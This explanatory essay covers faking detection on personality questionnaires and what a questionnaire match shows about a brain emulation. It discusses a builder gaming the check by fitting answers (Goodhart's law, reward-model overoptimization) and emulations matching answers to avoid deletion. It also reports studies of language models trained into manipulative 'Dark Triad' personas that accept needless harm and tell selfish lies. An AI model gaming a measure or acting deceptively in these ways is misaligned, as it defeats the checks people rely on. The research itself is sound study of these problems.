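Using every answer may help less on a short questionnaire. *Lying on the Dissection Table* compared programs that used every answer with programs that used only total scores. Using every answer helped on computerised sorting tasks with at least 220 responses, but made no detectable difference on questionnaires with 10 to 16 items. The BFI-2 falls in between, with 60 items. A tester who has only the five trait scores can't use any of these methods, which is a good reason to store the individual answers.

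Nie argues that pattern methods generally classify people more accurately than lie scales do. But the lie scales in the experiment with 448 students were right 85% to 93% of the time, which is better than any of the figures above. Accuracy depends heavily on how blatantly the participants fake, so a comparison between studies can favour either kind of detector.

### Honest people who look like fakers

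Nie and colleagues also found that all three methods tended to assign higher probabilities of faking to people with higher true personality scores, with moderate to strong correlations. The methods therefore share the main weakness of lie scales, because an honest person who really is calm, organised and friendly gives many of the same answers as a faker.

Despite these mistakes, Nie and colleagues concluded that removing suspected fakers does more good than harm. In Nie's earlier simulations of hiring, however, removing suspects reduced the proportion of fakers among the people hired but did not weaken the new employees' intention to quit, which was the outcome the employer cared about.

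The same mistakes would do more damage in an emulation check. An employer who wrongly rejects an honest applicant can hire someone else, but a tester who wrongly rejects a baseline may have no other questionnaire from the person being emulated.

### Why faking can be faster or slower

In the early 1970s, psychologists proposed using response times to detect faking, and they have disagreed ever since about what to look for. Faking should be quick if people pick the flattering option without thinking about whether it is true, but slow if they first think of the honest answer, suppress it and choose a better one. Nie lists studies that support each view. Eye-tracking results are also mixed, as fakers' eyes came to rest on parts of the screen less often than honest people's in one study and more often in another.

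Both views can be right if people fake in different ways. Among the German police applicants, Seitz and Ulitzsch found a median response time of 5.86 seconds for answers that their model classed as honest, 6.50 for those edited to look better and 4.74 for those driven only by desirability. They suggest that people skip forming an honest answer when a researcher tells them to fake, but form one and edit it when the pressure to look good is subtler. The two kinds of experiment would then find opposite effects on response times.

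Seitz and Ulitzsch assumed part of this result by building the model so that edited answers would take longer on average than honest ones. They did not assume that answers driven only by desirability would be the fastest. The three sets of times overlap a great deal, so no cut-off in seconds could separate them.

A faker's response time may also depend on which answer they choose. According to the *congruence model*, people who are faking good answer quickly when an answer fits the flattering picture they have in mind, and slowly when they admit a fault to seem believable. Most of the support for this came from scales with at least 60 items and from participants who knew that researchers might detect faking. Röhner and Holden (2021), in *Challenging response latencies in faking detection*, tested the model on a 12-item extraversion scale and a 16-item scale about enjoying thinking, without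 warning participants that faking might be detected. Among people faking good, the expected delay appeared only on the extraversion scale.

Even that result comes from few people. Röhner and Holden had to exclude 56 of the 76 participants who faked high extraversion, because those 56 had not given both favourable and unfavourable answers. The BFI-2 also has twelve items per trait, so many blatant fakers would give no unfavourable answers to time.

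Response times also depend on how fast someone reads and how long the item is. Röhner and Holden adjusted for this by comparing each time with the person's own average and then with the usual time for that item. *Faking Fast and Slow* compares a person's times on the questions of interest with their times on control questions. Whoever records a baseline could include some neutral questions as controls and save the time for each answer, since nobody can reconstruct it later. But people who know about the timing may be able to defeat this check, for instance by pausing before every answer.

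### Combining answers with times

In *Introducing Machine Learning to Detect Personality Faking-Good in a Male Sample* (2019), Mazza, Monaro and colleagues gave a 338-item version of the MMPI to 175 male graduates aged 23 to 32. Some answered honestly, and others tried to look good without getting caught. The researchers also told about half of each group to answer as fast as they could.

Without time pressure, the fakers averaged 11.6 minutes on the first 112 items, compared with 7.5 minutes for the honest participants. One program learned a single rule, which classified anyone who took more than nine minutes as a faker.

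Mazza and colleagues trained their programs on 135 of the men and kept the other 40 for a final test. Without time pressure, five programs were right 97% to 100% of the time in tests that held out a tenth of the training group at a time, but only 75% to 85% of the time on 20 new men. Under time pressure, all five correctly classified 19 of the other 20 new men (95%). With so few people, the true accuracy of a program that got 19 of 20 right could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. For the programs that got 15 of 20 right, the range is about 51% to 91%.

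The times were still more useful than the questionnaire's own validity scales. Without time pressure, programs using only the times were right 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 55% to 65% for programs using only those scales. The cut-offs in the questionnaire's manual caught none of the 20 fakers among the new participants.

Mazza and colleagues recommend time pressure because people who are rushing exaggerate more blatantly. Time pressure is a poor choice for recording a baseline, because the tester needs honest answers, and encouraging people to exaggerate makes the record worse even if it makes the exaggeration easier to spot.

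The effect of time pressure is also uncertain. Monaro, Mazza and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting faking-good response style in personality questionnaires with four choice alternatives*, did not find that it raised faked scores. They had 120 people answer 22 lie-scale items twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job they wanted, while software tracked their mouse movements. Programs that combined these movements with lie-scale scores correctly distinguished honest from faked responses 85% to 87% of the time.

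Mouse measures alone distinguished honest people from fakers with 76% to 83% accuracy on one of the two lie scales, but only 55% to 57% on the other, barely better than chance. The items on the second scale were longer and often contained negations, as in an item about never having met anyone you didn't like. Monaro and colleagues suggest that negations slow everyone down and hide the difference between honest people and fakers.

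The mouse measures may also have partly recorded the answers themselves. On the first scale, the average velocity was positive for honest answers and negative for faked ones, so the measure seems to reflect direction as well as speed, and the direction depends on which button the person clicks. On a scale where the flattering answer is sometimes "true" and sometimes "false", these directions would partly cancel. On the second scale, the effect of faking on vertical velocity depended strongly on whether an item contained a negation, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, the programs learned less from timing than the results suggest.

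All of these programs were trained on answers from people who faked because a researcher asked them to. For example, the 947 online workers whose answers were used to train Nie's random forest were paid 55 cents each and weren't applying for a job. Real applicants may exaggerate less or only on some items, and researchers can't label their answers for training because they don't know which ones are faked. *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings* calls for larger studies that use real applicants and test the same people more than once.

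People also fake in too many ways for one experiment to cover. Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025), in *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales*, analysed 533 accounts in which participants explained how they had faked. They identified 22 general behaviours and 13 more specific ones, including playing a role and trying to avoid detection. Many people combined several. They conclude that nobody has yet found a valid way to detect faking with high accuracy.

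### Sorting answers without knowing who faked

Researchers can use a *mixture model* to look for faking without labelled examples. It assumes that the data come from hidden groups and estimates how likely each person or answer is to belong to each one. Cao, Finos and colleagues (2023) use two groups in *A novel CFA+EFA model to detect aberrant respondents*. In one, the answers correlate as the questionnaire's design predicts. In the other, the correlations can take whatever form fits the data best. For faking, they found that one underlying factor is enough to model the second group, because the wish to look good affects answers about every trait. But careless answers also depart from the expected correlations, so people who give them can end up in the second group too.

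*Disentangling qualitatively different faking strategies in high stakes personality assessments* (Seitz et al., 2025) used a mixture model to sort people by how they faked. Seitz and Ulitzsch's model sorts each answer separately, because someone may be honest about being shy but exaggerate how organised they are. It also uses the time each answer took.

For one item, let θ be the person's level on the trait that the item measures, and η the strength of their pull towards desirable answers. The answer options k run from 0 to 6, and dₖ is how desirable option k looks to someone applying for the job. In slightly simplified form, the model gives every option a weight, which depends on the kind of answer:

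- honest: exp(aθk + cₖ)
- edited: exp(aθk + bηdₖ + cₖ)
- driven only by desirability: exp(bηdₖ + cₖ)

The probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all seven weights. The number a describes how strongly the item reflects the trait, and b describes how strongly it reflects the pull towards desirable answers. The number cₖ allows some options to be more popular than others, and it differs between the three kinds of answer. The formula for honest answers leaves out desirability, and the last formula leaves out the trait.

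The values of dₖ come from 74 people who rated how desirable each option would look in an application to train as a police officer. For some items, the most desirable option was in the middle rather than at an extreme. An applicant who moves towards the middle on such an item may be faking, and a detector that looks only for extreme answers would miss it.

The model estimated that 48.6% of the answers from the 1,824 police applicants were honest, 25.9% were edited and 25.5% were driven only by desirability. For 632 applicants, about a third, it found all three kinds of answer. Edited answers still carry some information about the person, so a tester needn't discard them.

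A single answer is hard to classify, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the top option accounts for 20% of honest answers, 40% of edited ones and 60% of those driven only by desirability (these figures are invented). Given the estimated shares of the three kinds, a top answer has a 27% chance of being honest, a 29% chance of being edited and a 43% chance of being driven only by desirability. If the person also took between four and five seconds, as happens for 17%, 14% and 20% of the three kinds, the chances become 27%, 24% and 50%. Knowing the time helps a little, but the most likely classification is still wrong half the time.

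In simulated data based on the police results, the model classified 63.3% of individual answers correctly, and 58.5% without response times. Calling every answer honest would have been right nearly half the time. The model's accuracy on real data is unknown, because nobody knows which of the applicants' answers were honest. It is probably lower, since real answers won't follow the model's assumptions exactly, as the simulated ones did.

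The model also estimated that more conscientious applicants faked less, with correlations of −.24 and −.31 for its two measures of faking. This may be true, but the model would produce the same pattern if it misclassified some honest claims of conscientiousness as faking, the error Nie and colleagues found in other detectors. Seitz and Ulitzsch think the correlations are too small to suggest that the model counts too much of people's personality as faking. They recommend checking the model's corrected trait scores against measures that are harder to fake.

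Fitting the model to a simulated sample of 500 people took about twelve hours on a powerful computer. Once researchers have fitted it to a large group, they can analyse each new person in seconds, but no such group exists for emulation baselines. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which answers are desirable, which is less plausible for emulation baselines than for people applying to the same employer.

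### What a warning means for one baseline

Suppose a tester has 1,000 baselines, 300 of them faked, in line with the common estimate for job applicants. Suppose also that a detector flags 70% of the faked baselines (its *sensitivity*) and passes 90% of the honest ones (its *specificity*). Both percentages are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked | 210 | 90 | 300 |
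| Honest | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

A flag raises the probability of faking from 30% to 75%, so one in four of the people flagged was honest. A pass lowers it to 12.5%, so one in eight of the baselines that pass is faked. The detector classifies 840 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 84%, compared with 70% for a tester who called everyone honest.

The same detector's flags are less reliable when faking is rare. If only 100 of the 1,000 people had faked, it would flag 70 of them along with 90 honest people, so most of its flags would be wrong. Many of the real detectors are also less accurate than this one. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 75%, close to the results for random forests and boosted trees, would flag 225 fakers and 175 honest people among the original 1,000, so only 56% of its flags would be right.

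False alarms won't be spread evenly among honest people either. Suppose 100 of the 700 honest people really have very desirable personalities, and they account for half of the 70 false alarms. Someone in this group then has a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with about 6% for the other honest people. This difference isn't visible in the detector's overall specificity of 90%.

Combining the detector with a lie scale helps less than it seems to, because the two tests' errors are probably related. Scrupulous people who describe themselves accurately tend to get high scores on both. If the errors were unrelated and the lie scale correctly classified 85% of both fakers and honest people, a person who failed both tests would have a 94% probability of having faked. If the errors are related, that probability is lower, and it is lowest for people whose good qualities are real.

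Errors about individuals matter less when estimating how common faking is in a group. If p is the proportion of people who faked, the proportion flagged should be 0.7p + 0.1(1 − p). In the example, 28% were flagged, which gives p = (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 30%, the correct figure. An organisation that recorded many baselines could use this method to compare procedures. If it flagged only 16% of the baselines recorded in private, the estimate for that group would be 10%. However, the estimate depends on the detector's assumed accuracy. If the sensitivity were 50% instead of 70%, the 28% flagged would mean that 45% of the group had faked.

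A flag on one person's answers should be treated as cautiously as a high lie-scale score. A 75% probability of faking isn't enough to declare the baseline faked, and a pass doesn't establish that the person was honest. The detectors would help even less in judging the emulation's answers if its builder had copied the baseline, because they are designed to flag overly flattering answers and the builder only has to reproduce the person's own profile.

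## What a match shows when the builder had the baseline answers

Suppose a hospital pays for an emulation only if its five trait scores come within 0.3 points of the person's. The builder has the person's baseline answers, so it adjusts the emulation until its scores are close enough. But many different minds would give those scores. An emulation is *altered* if it differs from the person in some way that matters, and *faithful* if it doesn't. If altered emulations can match as easily as faithful ones, a match no longer helps to tell them apart.

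The reasons to expect this are that a personality profile leaves much about a person unspecified, and that other measures tend to become less reliable once someone aims for a particular score.

### How many minds fit one profile

If the five traits are independent and scores on each follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.6, a tolerance of 0.3 points is half an SD. About 38.3% of people score within half an SD of the average on any one trait. Someone average on all five therefore matches 0.383⁵, or about 0.8%, of people, which is roughly 66 million out of 8 billion. Real traits correlate somewhat, which makes the number larger.

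Far fewer people share an unusual profile. Someone two standard deviations from the average on all five traits would share a profile with only about 6,500 people. But fewer than one person in fifty is that far from the average on even two of the five.

A tolerance of 0.3 points is also so strict that the real person would usually fail. Suppose every trait has the retest reliability of .83 that Soto and John found for conscientiousness. This seems about right, since *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports .85 for conscientiousness and agreeableness and .89 for extraversion. An honest person would then score within 0.3 points of their earlier score 61% of the time on one trait, but only about 8% of the time on all five. To pass the real person nine times in ten, the tester would need a tolerance of about 0.8 points, and 38% of all people would then match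 an average profile.

Repeating the questionnaire helps a lot. With four independent sittings each, a tolerance of 0.4 points would pass the real person nine times in ten, but about 4% of people, or more than 300 million, would still match an average profile.

Two people can also get the same score by giving very different answers. *If Gordon Allport was right* (Toomela, 2025) gives the example of two statements, one saying that the respondent enjoys talking to people and the other that they don't get much pleasure from it. Someone who is neutral about both gets the same total as someone who strongly agrees with both. The second person may love conversation in some settings and dread it in others. A builder trying to match the total could produce either of them.

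A tester who compares all sixty answers has more information than one who compares five scores. Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so singling out one person among 8 billion takes 33 bits. Five scores with a reliability of .83 carry only about 6 bits of lasting information in total.

The sixty answers hold at most 139 bits, but much of that is noise. Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, retested 416 people after 13 days on a questionnaire that measures six traits. The median retest correlation was .88 for whole traits but only .65 for single items. If answers behaved like bell-curve measurements with a reliability of .65, each would carry about three-quarters of a bit, or 45 bits in total. The twelve items for each trait also overlap, which lowers the total to roughly 33 bits.

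That might be just enough to pick out one living person, but a builder could also produce minds that have never existed, including thousands of slightly different versions of the same person. A version that had lost its memories of one summer, or had changed its mind about who should inherit the house, might still give the same sixty answers. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, makes a similar point about AI copies of people, and treats matching someone's questionnaire answers as a narrow part of resembling them.

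### Why a builder would settle on the wrong one

A builder working from a scanned brain still has some choice about which mind it produces. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong each connection is. Many of the missing settings can't be worked out from the wiring alone, and even recordings of the brain's activity often fail to settle them. The builder has to choose the rest, and if its reward depends on sixty answers, it will tend to choose settings that produce those answers.

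A builder who had the baseline answers could match them by blind trial and error. If every attempt produced the mind of a random person, the builder would need fewer than 300 attempts for a 90% chance of matching an average profile within 0.3 points. Matching someone two SDs from the average on every trait would take nearly 3 million. A builder who could see which changes brought the scores closer would need far fewer attempts.

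Researchers call this kind of problem *Goodhart's law*. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes leaked test questions as an extreme case, because a high score may then reflect familiarity with the test more than ability. A builder that holds the baseline has the answers as well as the questions.

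*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a measure can fail. One is that picking the highest scorer partly selects for luck. A builder that makes a hundred candidate emulations and submits the closest match will tend to submit one whose answers matched the baseline partly by chance. A measure can also fail because somebody changes the score directly, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. A builder would do the equivalent by adjusting only how the emulation fills in questionnaires.

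Neither of these requires a builder that means to deceive. Only one of the four broad categories that Manheim and Garrabrant describe involves an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models that optimised an imperfect measure of answer quality, and considered those models too weak to manipulate the measure on purpose. It suggests that if good answers tend to be longer because they contain more information, a system optimised for the measure may still write longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a builder could end up with an altered emulation because nothing in the builder's reward penalised the alteration.

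Manheim and Garrabrant expect these effects to grow with the power of the optimiser. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give a mathematical version of this concern in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, a designer can't fully describe what they want, so an AI system pursues an approximation. A k-bit description can't convey more than k bits about the designer's wishes. Under the conditions they set out, a very capable system pursuing too crude an approximation does terrible damage, while one that acts at random does little.

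The model concerns AI systems acting in the world and doesn't apply directly to emulations, but something similar seems likely for them. A clumsy builder who tried to match sixty answers would often fail, and the tester would notice, but a skilled one would succeed, perhaps by building whichever matching mind was easiest to make.

### How far a match should change the tester's mind

Suppose that before the check the tester thinks an emulation is equally likely to be faithful or altered. If 90% of faithful emulations and 10% of altered ones match, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a matching emulation is faithful is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. Now suppose the builder has fitted the altered ones to the baseline, so that 99% of them match. The probability is then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99), or 48%, which is slightly below the 50% the tester started with, so the tester has learned almost nothing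 from the match.

All these rates are illustrative. The fitted emulations match more often than the faithful ones because the builder tuned them to the recorded answers, including anything accidental in those answers. A faithful emulation varies from one sitting to the next, as the person did. If the builder tuned the faithful emulations as well, both kinds would match 99% of the time, and a match would not change the odds that an emulation is faithful.

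The tester may not know whether the builder fitted an emulation to the baseline answers. If the builder fits half of the altered emulations it produces, a match raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 62%. If it fits only a tenth of them, a match raises the probability to 83%. The tester therefore needs to know how the builder used the baseline at least as much as the result.

Published research on people can't supply the 10%, because studies of retest reliability and agreement with friends involve people whom nobody adjusted to fit the questionnaire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a correlation between a measure and a goal doesn't establish that maximising the measure will maximise the goal, and that designers need to validate a measure under the pressures it will face. For an emulation check, that would mean finding out how often altered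 emulations match when their builder has a reason to make them match.

### Looking for signs of fitting

The methods for catching human fakers are little help, because the profile a fitted emulation copies may not be flattering. If the person was untidy and anxious, the emulation will describe itself that way. If the baseline included a lie scale, the builder can have the emulation admit to the same minor faults the person did.

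The descriptions may not be true of the emulation either. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn in *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) that AI systems can imitate humility or caution without any stable tendency behind it. For example, a model may admit that it could be wrong and still be badly overconfident. In the same way, an emulation could describe itself as untidy but keep its desk very tidy.

A match that is too good would be a better sign of fitting. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* concludes that people construct their answers to personality items at the time rather than retrieving ready-made ones from memory, and some answers change when the items are repeated. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had more than a thousand Americans answer a Big Five questionnaire twice, two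 weeks apart. The participants' trait scores changed by 0.30 points on average. The figures used here for the BFI-2 imply an average change of 0.28.

With variation of that size, an honest person has about one chance in 130,000 of getting the same five scores twice. The chance that each score changes by no more than one step on a single answer is about one in 600. An emulation that came this close to the baseline scores would deserve careful scrutiny.

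There could be an innocent explanation. Some people are unusually consistent. Or the person may have died soon after recording the baseline, so a faithful emulation might remember many of the answers and repeat them. The tester could check whether memory explains the match by asking the emulation what it remembers of the session, or by reordering and rewording the items.

An emulation may have been altered even if its answers don't match the baseline suspiciously closely. A builder could aim at the right trait levels and let the individual answers vary about as much as a person's do. The builder might not even need to do this deliberately, because if an altered emulation had the person's trait levels and ordinary human inconsistency, its differences from the baseline would look normal. Brunet argues that since people are not consistent with themselves, a good copy should vary as the original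 would have varied. That standard is sensible, but an altered emulation can also meet it on a questionnaire.

If the baseline includes response times, the tester can look at which of the emulation's answers differ from the person's. The study of subjective confidence found that people were more likely to repeat answers they had given quickly and confidently. A faithful emulation should therefore differ mainly on the items the person answered slowly. This pattern is harder to produce by accident, but a builder that had the response times could produce it deliberately.

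### When the person exaggerated

Fitting does the most harm when the baseline is too flattering. In the earlier example, a person exaggerated their conscientiousness by 0.35 points at all four sittings. A faithful emulation that answers honestly will match on that trait only about 39% of the time, while one that the builder has fitted to the flattering answers will match 99% of the time.

Starting from even odds, a match now lowers the probability that the emulation is faithful to 28%. If half the emulations were faithful and the builder had fitted all the others, a tester who accepted every match and rejected every mismatch would judge only 20% of them correctly, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. The tester can't fix this by accepting mismatches instead, because they don't know that the person exaggerated, and altered emulations that the builder hasn't fitted will also fail to match.

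The builder could fit the flattering answers in at least two ways. Making the emulation more conscientious would give the relatives someone tidier than the person they knew, and possibly stricter and less forgiving. If the builder changed only the emulation's answers to questions about conscientiousness, the relatives would get the same untidy person, who now overestimates their own tidiness. The second change seems less harmful in itself, but the match would then be no evidence about how conscientious the emulation is, or about the rest of its personality.

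Some people might welcome the first kind of change, and the emulation may be pleased with it. But if the check was meant to show whether the emulation resembled the person as they were, it has failed.

### An emulation that wants to pass

The emulation may have its own reasons to pass. If failing could mean deletion, or losing a home or a marriage, it has more at stake than a job applicant. But looking good helps it only if the person's own answers looked good, so its best strategy is to give the same answers the person gave.

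The emulation may be able to match the baseline answers without the builder's help. If the scan took place after the baseline session, the emulation may remember some of the answers, and it can guess many of the others by thinking about what it used to be like. An emulation that finds itself much calmer than it remembers being might still agree that it worries a lot. It needn't regard this as a lie, because it is describing the person it believes itself to be. The questionnaire would then miss the alteration.

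If an emulation consults its memories when answering, the effect on the odds is much the same as that of fitting. A faithful emulation gains little by doing so, since its own answers would mostly match anyway, but an altered one could gain a great deal. The more the emulation cares about the result, the closer the match rates of faithful and altered emulations are likely to be.

An emulation that doesn't remember the baseline answers might fall back on ordinary faking and overshoot an honest baseline. Others might prefer to fail, perhaps because they face the person's debts or don't regard themselves as the same person. They could easily give sixty answers that are clearly unlike the person's.

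The emulation's beliefs about the consequences may matter more than the consequences themselves. Brunet conjectures that AI copies will behave differently from people in the long run if they know their operators can undo whatever happens to them, and proposes an experiment that varies a copy's beliefs about this separately from what the operator does. On this view, a tester's promise that failing would lead only to further checks would make the emulation's answers more honest only if the emulation believed it.

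In principle, a tester could measure the pressure directly, which no psychologist can do with a person. The tester could start two copies of the emulation from the same saved state and tell one that its answers will decide the result and the other that they won't. Both statements could be true. A large difference between the copies' answers would suggest that the emulation was responding to the stakes. But someone would then have to decide what to do with the second copy. Brunet regards creating short-lived copies that have something to lose as a serious moral matter, and the worry is greater here if the copy is an emulated person.

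### When the result is still useful

The check is still useful, because a mismatch can be informative. Many of the errors a builder might make would be crude. If a calm person's emulation scores two SDs too high on neuroticism, the difference is 1.2 points, more than three times the SD of the differences between honest sittings. A difference that large needs an explanation even if the builder was trying hard to match the baseline.

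With the earlier figures, if the builder fits half of the altered emulations, a mismatch lowers the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 18%. A mismatch counts against the emulation as long as the builder fits fewer than about nine in ten of the altered ones. If the builder fitted all of them, almost no altered emulations would fail, and most failures would be faithful emulations that mismatched by chance. A mismatch would then raise the probability of faithfulness to 91%. This case is extreme because the builder would have to fit nearly all the altered emulations and hardly any of the faithful ones.

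A small mismatch is weak evidence against an emulation even if the builder never saw the baseline, because people can change quickly. In *Personality stability and change across the academic semester*, students rated their personality over the past week twice, early in the semester and about six weeks later. Their average conscientiousness fell from 3.52 to 3.28. Ratings of a single week probably change more than people's general view of themselves, but having just learned of its own death may also affect an emulation's answers. A mismatch is therefore most useful when it is large and the baseline is recent and honest.

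A stronger defence of the check is that copying the brain accurately may be the builder's easiest way to match the baseline answers. A builder that copies it well gets all sixty answers without further effort. Making an altered mind that gives the same answers might take extra work, and a builder rewarded only for matching would have no reason to do it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show mathematically why this could go either way. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is everything else that raises the measure. Here M would be the closeness of the match, G the faithfulness of the emulation, and ξ any tuning that improves the match without making the emulation more faithful. If G and ξ are unrelated, both follow bell curves, and G has the larger variance, then selecting for ever higher values of M also keeps raising G. At high values of M, G accounts on average for a share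 a / (a + b) of M, where a and b are the variances of G and ξ, so if a is 3 and b is 1, that share is three-quarters. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

They also give an example in which extreme values of ξ are much more common than extreme values of G, and high ξ tends to go with low G. Selecting for a high M then drives G towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar range, from cases where further optimisation achieves nothing to cases where it does harm. These results are only a rough guide to an emulation check, partly because a match can't be better than perfect, whereas M in the mathematics can rise without limit.

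An emulation's builder may be able to improve a poor match without improving the copy. If the scan fixes nearly all of the brain's settings and the builder can't easily change the answers alone, the best way to improve the match is to find and correct mistakes in the copy, so fitting would make the emulation more faithful. Tuning the answers is likely to be easier than improving the copy if the scan leaves many settings open, or if a small adjustment can change how the emulation describes itself.

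The defence also assumes that the builder doesn't care which mind it makes. A company might want emulations that are cheaper to run or less likely to complain, which would give its builder a reason to alter them. The builder would then also have to make the altered emulation's answers match the baseline.

A client could reward the builder for copying accurately instead of for the answers. Marklund and colleagues similarly distinguish objectives based on the outcomes of an AI system's actions from objectives based directly on the actions, and they see the danger in the first kind. But someone would then have to inspect the copying, and the tester used a questionnaire because that is difficult. Suppose an inspection has made the tester 95% sure that the emulation is faithful. If altered emulations would match 99% of the time and faithful ones 90% of the time, the tester will still be about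 95% sure after a match, almost entirely because of the inspection.

The questionnaire is much more useful if the builder never sees some of the answers. If the builder has seen them all, what a match shows depends largely on how easily an AI system can change a mind's answers without changing much else. The closest evidence on this comes from experiments on language models.

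## Experiments with AI models made to fit a personality profile

Nobody can yet alter an emulation and see what else changes, but researchers can easily give a new personality to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They describe a character in the prompt, or train the model further on a few examples, and then compare its questionnaire answers with its behaviour. If the answers can change while the behaviour stays the same, the builder of an emulation might match a person's baseline questionnaire answers and still get the rest of the person wrong.

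Experiments on language models may exaggerate the danger that an emulation's questionnaire answers will not match its behaviour. A language model learns by predicting text from a vast number of writers and can imitate many of them, so its answers do not describe any single person. Its training text probably also included the common questionnaires and discussions of what they measure. An emulation's answers and behaviour would both come from a copy of one person's brain, so it should be harder to change one without the other. The experiments may also understate the danger, because most of them change a model with a few lines of text, whereas an emulation's builder could adjust many settings while watching the questionnaire score.

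### Prompts that change the answers more than the behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling 12 language models to be agreeable made them more sycophantic, meaning readier to side with the user. Agreeable people tend to give way more often, so an agreeable model should too. Each model answered moral dilemmas with no objectively right answer, then answered them again after seeing an opposing opinion from the user. The researchers counted how often it switched sides.

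The researchers then used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had received the agreeable prompt. The coefficient was β = 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. A score one SD higher multiplies the odds that the prompt was present by e^β, which is about 52 for self-reported agreeableness and 1.03 for sycophancy, so the model's sycophantic behaviour was almost no help in detecting the prompt.

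Other wordings of the prompt gave similar results. The coefficients ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. The highest sycophancy coefficient was statistically significant, so some prompts may have had a small effect on behaviour. A prompt describing a self-controlled character also changed the models' self-descriptions, but it had no detectable effect on how many risks they took in a card game.

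The models' answers predicted their behaviour poorly even without these prompts. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, about what chance would give. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of the links ran in the human direction. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but neither figure was clearly better than chance. The gap between answers and behaviour may therefore be narrower in larger models.

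One objection is that agreeableness is too broad to predict whether someone will switch sides on a moral dilemma. Even in people, a broad trait rarely correlates above .20 with a specific act. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by asking 11 models about specific intentions as well as the Big Five. For instance, they asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game, rather than whether it was cautious, and then had it play the game.

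When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers did predict behaviour. The correlation was .67 for honesty about the model's own confidence, .47 for sycophancy and .22 for risk-taking. The average was .40, close to what psychologists find in people. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, the correlation was −.59, so stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped responses. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour better than chance. Only three of 88 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about four, and two of the three were in the wrong direction.

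Most of the models lost even the specific link when the researchers asked the questions in one conversation and set the task in another. For sycophancy, the correlation fell from .47 to −.07, although the models described their intentions in much the same way both times. Asking a model about a policy seems to have made it more likely to follow that policy for the rest of the conversation. The correlation for honesty held up better, at .53, but only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link across the tasks. Giving the models detailed characters made their self-descriptions more consistent but did not restore the link in any model that had lost it.

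The Big Five result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers correlated scores from repeated runs of the same model, which differed mainly in settings such as how randomly it chose its words. A model's personality may hardly change between such runs, which would leave little for the questionnaire scores to predict. Han and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence, because their prompt changed the agreeableness scores a great deal but sycophancy hardly changed.

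An emulation that has just called itself patient on a questionnaire may try to act patiently in the behavioural test that follows. Waiting a day between the two might not help, because the emulation, unlike a model in a new conversation, would remember its answers. The tester could instead save the emulation's state before the questionnaire and start the behavioural test from that saved state.

### Training on questionnaire items

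A builder would probably change an emulation's settings rather than give it instructions, which is more like training a language model than prompting it. The best evidence that training on a questionnaire affects more than the answers to it is in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The "Dark Triad" consists of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers trained seven language models on items from questionnaires about these traits, each paired with the most extreme answer. The Machiavellian version of each model was trained on only 36 items, and a version combining all three traits on about 140.

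They then tested the models on a different Dark Triad questionnaire that shared no items with the training data, on moral dilemmas, and on a game in which a player can lie to gain at someone else's expense. In some dilemmas, harming one person would serve a greater good. In others, the harm was wrong whether judged by its consequences or by moral rules. The table gives the averages, with the result of answering at random added for comparison.

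| | Before training | Machiavellian training | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism on the new questionnaire (1 to 5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.0 |
| Accepts harm for a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 50% |
| Accepts harm that is wrong on either view | 22.3% | 54.0% | 50% |
| Selfish lies (out of 3) | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.5 |

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models had taken on a general persona instead of memorising answers. The score of 4.22 on the new questionnaire supports this, because random answering could not have produced it. Models trained on the opposite answers moved the other way, scoring below the untrained models on all three traits.

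The last two rows of the table are less convincing. Lulla and colleagues report that training on such short answers made the models generally worse at following instructions. If the training also made some of their choices more random, acceptance of pointless harm would rise towards 50% and the number of lies towards 1.5, roughly as observed. The rise to 71.2% on the greater-good dilemmas is harder to explain this way, though a habit of saying yes could account for some of it. Training probably changed the models' choices, but the evidence that it made them more deceptive is weak.

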